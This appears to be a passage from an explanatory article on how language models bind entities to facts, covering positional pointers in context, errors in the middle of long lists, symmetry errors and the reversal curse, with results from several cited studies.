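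The lower scores for Gemma and Llama understate how much their states contain about order. On one set of prompts, Zhou replaced the whole state with one from another list, where the question was about a different place. The models then named the food at that place in their own list in 80.9%, 72.0% and 51.3% of cases. On the same prompts, the ordinal vector produced this result in 55.5%, 44.3% and 25.8% of cases. The ordinal vector is an average difference, and evidently captures only part of what a complete state contains.

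Facts like "Alice loves Bob" need a second coordinate, because a question can ask for either person. Zhou used lists of three such facts with questions like "Whom does Alice love?" and "Who loves Bob?", and averaged the states for each combination of fact and argument slot into a template. These templates explained 82%, 65% and 70% of the variance in states for questions with new names, while templates based on the person in the question explained none.

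Some of that success may come from the wording, since "Whom does" and "Who" distinguish the two slots without reference to the facts. But the models also use the slot information. Adding the average change between slots made them name the other person in the same fact in 52%, 65% and 34% of cases. These tests used only active sentences, so, as with Zhang and McCoy's template, the slot could still be a position in the sentence rather than a role.

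In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) found a similar grid for longer texts, such as one in which Sean hails from Phoenix and lives in Perm while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. One direction in the cities' vectors tracked the order of the people, and another tracked the order of the relations. Shifting a vector along either direction lowered the original answer's score and raised the score of the answer in the next cell. Relations with similar meanings also had similar coordinates, so the grid reflects meaning as well as order.

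### Why the middle of a long list is harder

A pointer to a place becomes less precise when the context contains many facts. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found that models combine it with two other pointers. To separate the three pointers, they copied the last token's vector from one prompt into another. The receiving prompt was "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", with a question about Tim. The vector came from "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", with a question about Ann.

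| Mechanism | What the copied vector points to | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second fact | Jam |
| Lexical | The fact that mentions Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" itself | Pie |

The reflexive mechanism matters most when a question asks for the earlier word, as when the context says "Tim loves tea" and the question is "Who loves tea?" An autoregressive model computes the vector for "Tim" before it reaches "tea", so that vector can't include what Tim loves. The model can therefore use different mechanisms to find the first and second arguments of the same fact.

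In lists of 20 facts, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from facts near the one the positional mechanism pointed to. Gur-Arieh and colleagues modelled the positional signal as a bell curve over the list and the signals from the other two mechanisms as single spikes. This combination scored 0.95 for similarity to the model's answer probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. Using only an exact position scored 0.44, worse than treating all 20 answers as equally likely. Using only a blurred position scored between 0.69 and 0.84.

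Zhou's formula offers a geometric reason for the blur. If the error has standard deviation σ in every direction and two addresses are a distance d apart, the error carries the state past the midpoint with probability

1 − Φ(d / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d = 4σ this is 2.3%, and for d = σ it is 31%. In lists of eight facts, the last two addresses were only 44%, 13% and 25% as far apart as the first two in Qwen, Gemma and Llama. The ordinal vector's success in Qwen fell from 76% with four facts to 34% with eight. It worked best for the first fact, worse towards the middle, and usually a little better again for the last, which has a neighbour on only one side.

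These results come from interventions, and a weak positional signal need not cause an error in normal use. In an unaltered prompt, all three mechanisms point to the same fact, and the two more precise ones can make up for the imprecise positional one. But when Gur-Arieh and colleagues put up to 10,000 tokens of filler between the facts, the lexical mechanism weakened too, and the positional signal almost vanished for facts in the first half of the list, except the first. They suggest this may explain why models retrieve information less reliably from the middle of long texts.

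Models may favour the beginning and end of their context for at least two reasons. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives the pattern from the architecture, before any training. The causal mask favours the earliest tokens, while residual connections, which carry each token's vector past a layer unchanged, favour the final token. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) traces the pattern to training tasks, some of which require information from far back and others from the recent past. Both the architecture and the training tasks could contribute.

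### Errors that come from using order

Models that find facts by their position in the context rely heavily on order, and they can make mistakes by retrieving from the wrong position. If a model answers that Carol loves Bob, it may have ignored word order, or it may have retrieved the first fact instead of the second. With only two facts, both errors produce the same wrong answer.

Longer lists can help distinguish random errors from those caused by a blurred position. If the target is in the middle of a list of 20 facts, a wrong answer chosen at random would come from a neighboring fact about 11% of the time (2 in 19). A much higher share would suggest a blurred position. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that after an edit to CodeLlama 13B's activations, about 80% of its errors named an object one place from the target. The edit caused those errors,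 so the figure doesn't show how common they are without it. Unedited models also confuse positions. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), 56.1% of the errors in which earlier values interfered with a later one named a value from the right category but the wrong position. Only 0.2% named a value that had not appeared.

Reordering the facts would be a further check. If a model confuses neighbouring facts, its wrong answer should change when Carol's fact has different neighbours, whereas a model that ignores order would give the same answer every time.

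A model can also form the right binding and then fail to use it when it answers. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models eight pairs of words, followed by random tokens and a question about one pair. When the models were wrong, a probe found the right answer in their activations about 32% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight. Pushing the activations towards the probe's answer raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points across eight models.

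Binding can be hard even in short sentences. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) tested models on "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Each name occurs once with each verb, so a model that ignored word order would score 50% on questions about who prepares or consumes what. The models had to complete the answer without reasoning first. Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance, and much larger open models often failed, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded.

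Most models were nearly perfect when four separate sentences stated the same facts, so they could handle the names, verbs and objects. Bogdan and Lindsey attribute the difficulty to the word "food", whose vector has to carry two bindings. The models also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each name comes after the object and can carry its own binding. The original sentence's unusual construction may also contribute. A model that reasons in writing can avoid the difficulty by first restating the sentence as "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."

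## Facts learned in one direction

When a model has to recall a fact from its training data instead of finding it in its prompt, it can make two opposite errors. It may treat an asymmetric relation as symmetric, or it may fail to recall the fact in reverse, which is known as the reversal curse.

### Taking every relation to be symmetric

In *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) trained BERT from scratch on made-up facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object. Half of the 500 relations were symmetric, and the training data stated most of their facts in both directions. The researchers withheld one direction of some facts for testing, and BERT completed 98.4% of these correctly, so it seemed to have learned which relations were symmetric.

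BERT treated all the relations as symmetric. The other 250 linked entities at random, yet after training on "Anna r Ben", BERT completed "Ben r …" with "Anna" almost every time. Kassner and colleagues concede that this test was unfair, because nothing in the training data counted against symmetry. They therefore added relations with facts such as "Anna r Ben" and "Ben r Carol", in which Ben appears in both positions but no pair appears reversed. BERT memorised these facts perfectly, but it treated 85.15% of withheld facts as symmetric.

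The model made similar errors with converse relations. It could infer "soccer thrills John" from "John loves soccer", and it completed 87% of these withheld facts correctly. But it also produced false facts such as "soccer loves John" and "John thrills soccer". When the researchers added facts that were evidence against symmetry, accuracy on the withheld facts fell from 87% to 17%. They caution that a model trained on millions of examples of each relation might do better.

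### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found the opposite failure in autoregressive models. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first in 30 of the facts, and the description always came first in another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. A third group of facts appeared in both orders, to show the model that such sentences can be reversed.

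After training on sentences that put the description before the name, the largest GPT-3 model gave the correct name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the correct description from the name only 0.1% of the time. After training on sentences that put the name first, it gave the correct description from the name 50.0% of the time and the correct name from the description 0.0% of the time. The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because descriptions are harder to reproduce word for word than names.

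A model can answer wrongly and still have partial knowledge, so Berglund and colleagues also measured the probability it gave the correct name. This was no higher than the probability of a random name from the same data. Other training settings, a larger dataset and other model sizes didn't help. The failure also occurred with sentences that didn't use "is". Llama models answered new questions correctly more than 80% of the time after training on instructions of the form "Answer <question> with <answer>", but less than 7% of the time after training on "Answer with <answer> when you see <question>".

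GPT-4 showed a similar gap on real facts. It could name a parent for 79% of 1,000 celebrities, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When given the parent in each pair and asked for the child, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This result is less conclusive because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 may also have declined some questions about private people, although Llama models without safety training showed the same gap.

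The models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so they knew that "A is B" implies "B is A".

### Why the curse is not bag-of-words behaviour

Suppose a model learns "Anna is the mother of Ben" in training. The table shows how it would answer three questions under each failure, compared with a model that stores the fact as an unordered set of words.

| Query | Every relation taken as symmetric | Reversal curse | Unordered set of words |
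|---|---|---|---|
| Anna is the mother of … (Ben) | Right | Right | Right |
| Ben's mother is … (Anna) | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Ben is the mother of … (not Anna) | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

A model that stores an unordered set of words would make the same errors as Kassner and colleagues' BERT, so those errors could come from either ignoring word order or overusing a rule of symmetry. A model with the reversal curse gives the opposite pattern on the last two questions, because it can use the fact only in the direction it learned.

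### What left-to-right training changes

Berglund and colleagues suggest that training is "myopic", because learning to predict Ben after Anna changes what the model associates with Anna, regardless of whether the model will later have to predict Anna from Ben. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this for a one-layer model.

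Let Y(t, s) be the strength with which seeing the word s supports predicting the word t, and let α(s) be the attention that the model pays to s. The score of a possible answer t is the sum over all visible words s:

score(t) = Σ α(s) Y(t, s).

An autoregressive model predicts "Ben" while "Anna" is visible. If p(t) is the probability it gives to t and η is the learning rate, one training step has these effects:

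- Y(Ben, Anna) rises by η α(Anna) (1 − p(Ben)).
- Y(t, Anna) falls by η α(Anna) p(t) for every other word t.
- Y(t, Ben) stays the same for every t.

The question about Ben's mother depends on Y(Anna, Ben), which this training never changes. If each fact is two words long and all the links start at zero, training moves the probability of "Ben" after "Anna" toward 1 but leaves the probability of "Anna" after "Ben" at one divided by the vocabulary size. This fits the finding that GPT-3 assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

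A masked model sometimes has to fill in "Anna" while "Ben" is visible, which strengthens the stored link Y(Anna, Ben). "Ben" comes after the gap in the training sentence but before it in "Ben's mother is …". Jeon and colleagues argue that this difference in position matters little if position affects only the attention α and not Y, as with rotary encodings.

Their experiments support this. They trained one-layer models on pairs of letters in one order, surrounded by filler tokens, and tested them on the reverse order. With sequences of ten tokens, the autoregressive model got 0% right and a masked model with rotary encodings got 43.1%. A masked model that adds position vectors to the embeddings, which mixes position into Y, got 11.5%. With ALiBi, an encoding that only adds a distance term to the attention score, accuracy was 99.8%.

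Large models show the same contrast. Jeon and colleagues compared autoregressive models with masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in hidden words over several steps. They fine-tuned both kinds on facts stated in one direction. The table gives the results for T-REx, a set of facts that link an entity to a description.

| Model | Type | Trained direction | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
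| LLaDA 8B | Masked diffusion | 92.3% | 81.5% |
| Dream 7B | Masked diffusion | 83.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Autoregressive | 87.3% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Autoregressive | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | Autoregressive | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Dream began as an autoregressive model, which may explain why it did worse than LLaDA. Qwen3.5 can reason before it answers, but the test limited answers to 32 tokens, which left it almost no room to do so.

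The stored link Y(Anna, Ben) supports "Anna" as the answer to "Ben's mother is …", but also to "Ben is the mother of …", where that answer is wrong. To avoid Kassner's error, a model must also learn the directions in which each relation allows the link to be used. Jeon and colleagues leave this problem open.

### The source has to be a prediction target

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) directly tested whether a model must be trained to predict the first entity in a fact, which the paper calls the source. The paper writes a fact as "A > B" and its reverse as "B < A", where "<" stands for the converse relation. Most facts appeared in both directions in training, but the test facts appeared only as "A > B". The model then had to complete "B < …".

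Researchers compared ordinary next-word training with two alternatives. The first was masked training. The second, for autoregressive models, put a copy of the sentence, with some words hidden, in front of the complete sentence, as in "[hidden] > B, A > B". The model can then use B from the copy to predict A.

Ordinary next-word training scored close to 0%. The other methods did much better.

| Dataset | Masked training | Next-word training with a masked copy | Either method, source never hidden |
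|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal (symbols) | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The models for the symbols dataset were trained from scratch. For the other two datasets, the masked model was BERT-Large and the autoregressive model was Gemma 3 4B, so the gap between the first two columns may be due to other differences between the models as much as to the training methods.

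The last column shows that hiding other words is not enough if the source itself is never hidden. The masked model then never has to predict the source. The autoregressive model still predicts it in the complete sentence, but can copy it from the preceding version, so it never has to work out the source from B. The same limit applied in the forward direction. When Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid B from a masked model, the model couldn't complete "A > …" with B, even though B had been visible in every training example.

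A model that predicts A from B might have learned only that the two belong together. To test this, the researchers kept the original relation but swapped the entities. If the training data included "femp are more dangerous than glon", they asked the model to complete "glon are more dangerous than …". A model that had learned only an unordered association would answer "femp". The successful models never did so, either with the nonsense words or in the equivalent test with symbols.

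Kassner and colleagues' BERT made this error almost every time, probably because of differences in the training data. Half of Kassner's relations were symmetric, so swapping the entities and keeping the relation often produced a true fact. In Simple Reversal, each relation had a separate converse, and thousands of examples showed that the relation must change when the entities are swapped.

The test with symbols is the weaker of the two. The size of the dataset implies that each entity is the source of one fact for every relation, so the model had already learned a correct answer to "B > …". A strict bag-of-entities model would score A just as highly as that answer, so the 0% is still evidence against that kind of model. But the result doesn't show what a model would do with no correct answer to recall, and the test with nonsense words is better evidence on that point.

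### One stored fact or two

A model that answers both "A > …" and "B < …" may use one stored fact for both questions or a separate one for each. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for a shared fact in each model's activations at the point where it has to supply the answer. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart in both kinds of model, and in the masked model they were about as far apart as those for unrelated facts.

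A fixed step could still lead from any fact to its reverse, much as the step from "man" to "woman" in some word embeddings also leads from "king" to roughly "queen". To test this, the researchers subtracted the activations for a reversed fact from those for the original, and trained a linear classifier to distinguish the results from differences between other pairs of facts. The differences for reversals resembled those between unrelated facts in the autoregressive model with masked copies, and those between facts about the same source in the masked model. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that both models store the two directions as separate entries.

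That conclusion is plausible but not certain. The answer to "A > …" is B and the answer to "B < …" is A, so the activations at that point should differ even if both answers come from the same stored fact. The classifier may also have been too weak. A fact and its reverse have different relations, whereas the other pairs each shared one relation, and in the autoregressive model the classifier failed to detect even that difference. Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that a linear classifier could miss a nonlinear connection.

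Knowledge-editing experiments independently support the idea that models store the two directions of a fact separately. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which an edit changed a model's answer in the forward direction but not in the reverse direction.

Separate entries are also compatible with Jeon and colleagues' analysis. The links Y(Ben, Anna) and Y(Anna, Ben) are two different numbers, and a model can learn one without the other. In their analysis, the two word orders "… is the mother of Ben" and "Ben's mother is …" both use the link from Ben to Anna.

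### Word order or ignorance of converses

A model might fail to name Ben's mother because it doesn't know how "mother" relates to "child". Zhu, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (January 2026) by training small GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented families. The training text gave every relationship in both directions for some families, such as "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A", but in only one direction for the test families. The researchers separately varied whether a question required the converse relation and whether it required recalling the names in reverse order.

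| Question after "A is the father of B" | Needs the converse | Names in reverse order | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is the father of whom? | No | No | Higher |
| Who is the son of A? | Yes | No | Higher |
| Who is the father of B? | No | Yes | Much lower |
| B is the son of whom? | Yes | Yes | Much lower |

The best models answered more than 95% of questions like "Who is the son of A?" correctly, so they could use the converse. They did much worse on "Who is the father of B?", which uses the same relation as the training sentence, although they had been trained on questions in that form about the other families. The same gap appeared for symmetric relations such as "friend", which have no separate converse to learn. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the failure comes from word order rather than from not having learned converses.

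Two comparisons support them. The training text stated people's jobs in both orders, as in "A's job is chef" and "chef is the job of A", and the models did about equally well on both kinds of job question. A masked diffusion model trained on the same families also did no worse on reverse questions. Because the same models generated both kinds of answer about jobs, the job results suggest that the problem lies more in the order of the training text than in generating answers from left to right. But the jobs came from a list of 300, whereas each name was one of a million possible combinations, so jobs may have been easier to recall.

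The models did not always apply converses to new people. With 2,000 training families, they answered converse questions about people they had memorised but failed almost completely when the prompt introduced new names. With 10,000 families, they completed at least 95% of such prompts correctly if the training text used enough different wordings. With 200,000, they could no longer recall most of the test families, probably because these small models had too many names to memorise. Adding training families can therefore improve a model's ability to apply converses to new people while weakening its memory for particular people.

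### Ways around the curse for autoregressive models

Autoregressive training doesn't make reverse recall impossible. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave each entity its own vector instead of a multi-token name. They trained models on many facts in both directions and on others in only one, then tested the missing directions. The models' mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the right answer's rank) was 0.81 to 0.98. A model that always ranked the right answer second would score 0.5.

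The models failed when the entities had ordinary names of two tokens. Wang and Sun suggest two reasons. A model may represent Anna in one way when it reads her name and in another when it predicts it, which makes it hard to connect the two directions of a fact. Similar names may also interfere with each other during training. If the names of two entities activate a layer with strengths α and β, and training calls for the changes g₁ and g₂ to their representations, the first representation actually changes by

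η (|α|² g₁ + (α · β) g₂).

The second term is zero only if the activations don't overlap. In Zhu and colleagues' data, each name had three parts, each taken from a pool of 100, so many people shared part of their name. This could have contributed to the failure there as well. Jeon and colleagues' proof is consistent with Wang and Sun's success, because it covers training on a fact in one direction without other facts from which to learn a rule.

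Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, improved reverse recall without adding reversed facts. They added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to training data that included "Alice's husband is Bob". In a model with 1 billion parameters, accuracy on reverse questions rose from near zero to about 50%.

A small table of links shows why this could work. Here x is the missing link from Bob to Alice.

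| | Seeing Alice | Seeing Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting Alice | 1 | x |
| Predicting Bob | 1 | 1 |

The fact about the husband gives the 1 in the lower left, and the added sentences give the other two 1s. In the one-layer model that Ma and colleagues analyse, training favours the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure that tends to be lower when rows or columns repeat each other. The norm of this table is about 2.24 when x is 0 and falls to its minimum of 2 when x is 1. Without the added sentences, the norm is smallest when x is 0.

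The full proof also assumes that the vectors for "husband" and "wife" are exact opposites, so it builds in some knowledge of the converse. Practice at copying names can't be the whole explanation either, because the autoregressive model in Coda-Forno and colleagues' experiment could copy the source from the previous sentence and still had 0% reverse recall.

### Reversed recall in frontier models

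A large training set often contains the same fact in both orders, which can hide the reversal curse. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026), a study led by Google Research, tested how much of the curse remains in 13 models, including GPT-5.2, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The study used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One is that Bobby Paterson was the bassist who formed the band Love and Money with three former members of another group. The article mentions the band first, so the direct question asks for the bassist and the reverse question asks for the band.

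The researchers first checked whether a model had stored each fact by giving it the original text up to the answer. They then asked two direct and two reverse questions without that text. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked direct questions and 74.0% when asked reverse questions. Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reverse questions. GPT-5.2 had stored 92.1% of the facts but could answer all four questions for only 57.0%. That figure rises to 75.9% if facts it recalled only with thinking are included.

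The selection of stored facts might favour direct questions, because the check for storage requires the same answer as a direct question. Calderon and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on all the facts and compared answers of the same type, such as people or places. Reverse questions were still harder. But the researchers couldn't inspect the companies' training data, so "direct" means the order in one Wikipedia article, and a model may have learned some facts in the other order from other texts.

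Thinking reduced GPT-5's gap from 9 points to 2, raising its recall by 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones. When the models could choose from four options, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about as hard for the other four. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (2026), Google's summary of the study, Calderon and Yona conclude that "The reversal curse is a recall problem", meaning that models have the connection in both directions but can't always retrieve it.

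A model can answer the multiple-choice questions with knowledge in the direct order alone. When "Love and Money" is among the options, the model can start from the band, recall its bassist and check whether the name matches the question. Thinking could help in the same way if the model lists Scottish bands of the 1980s and checks what it knows about the members of each.
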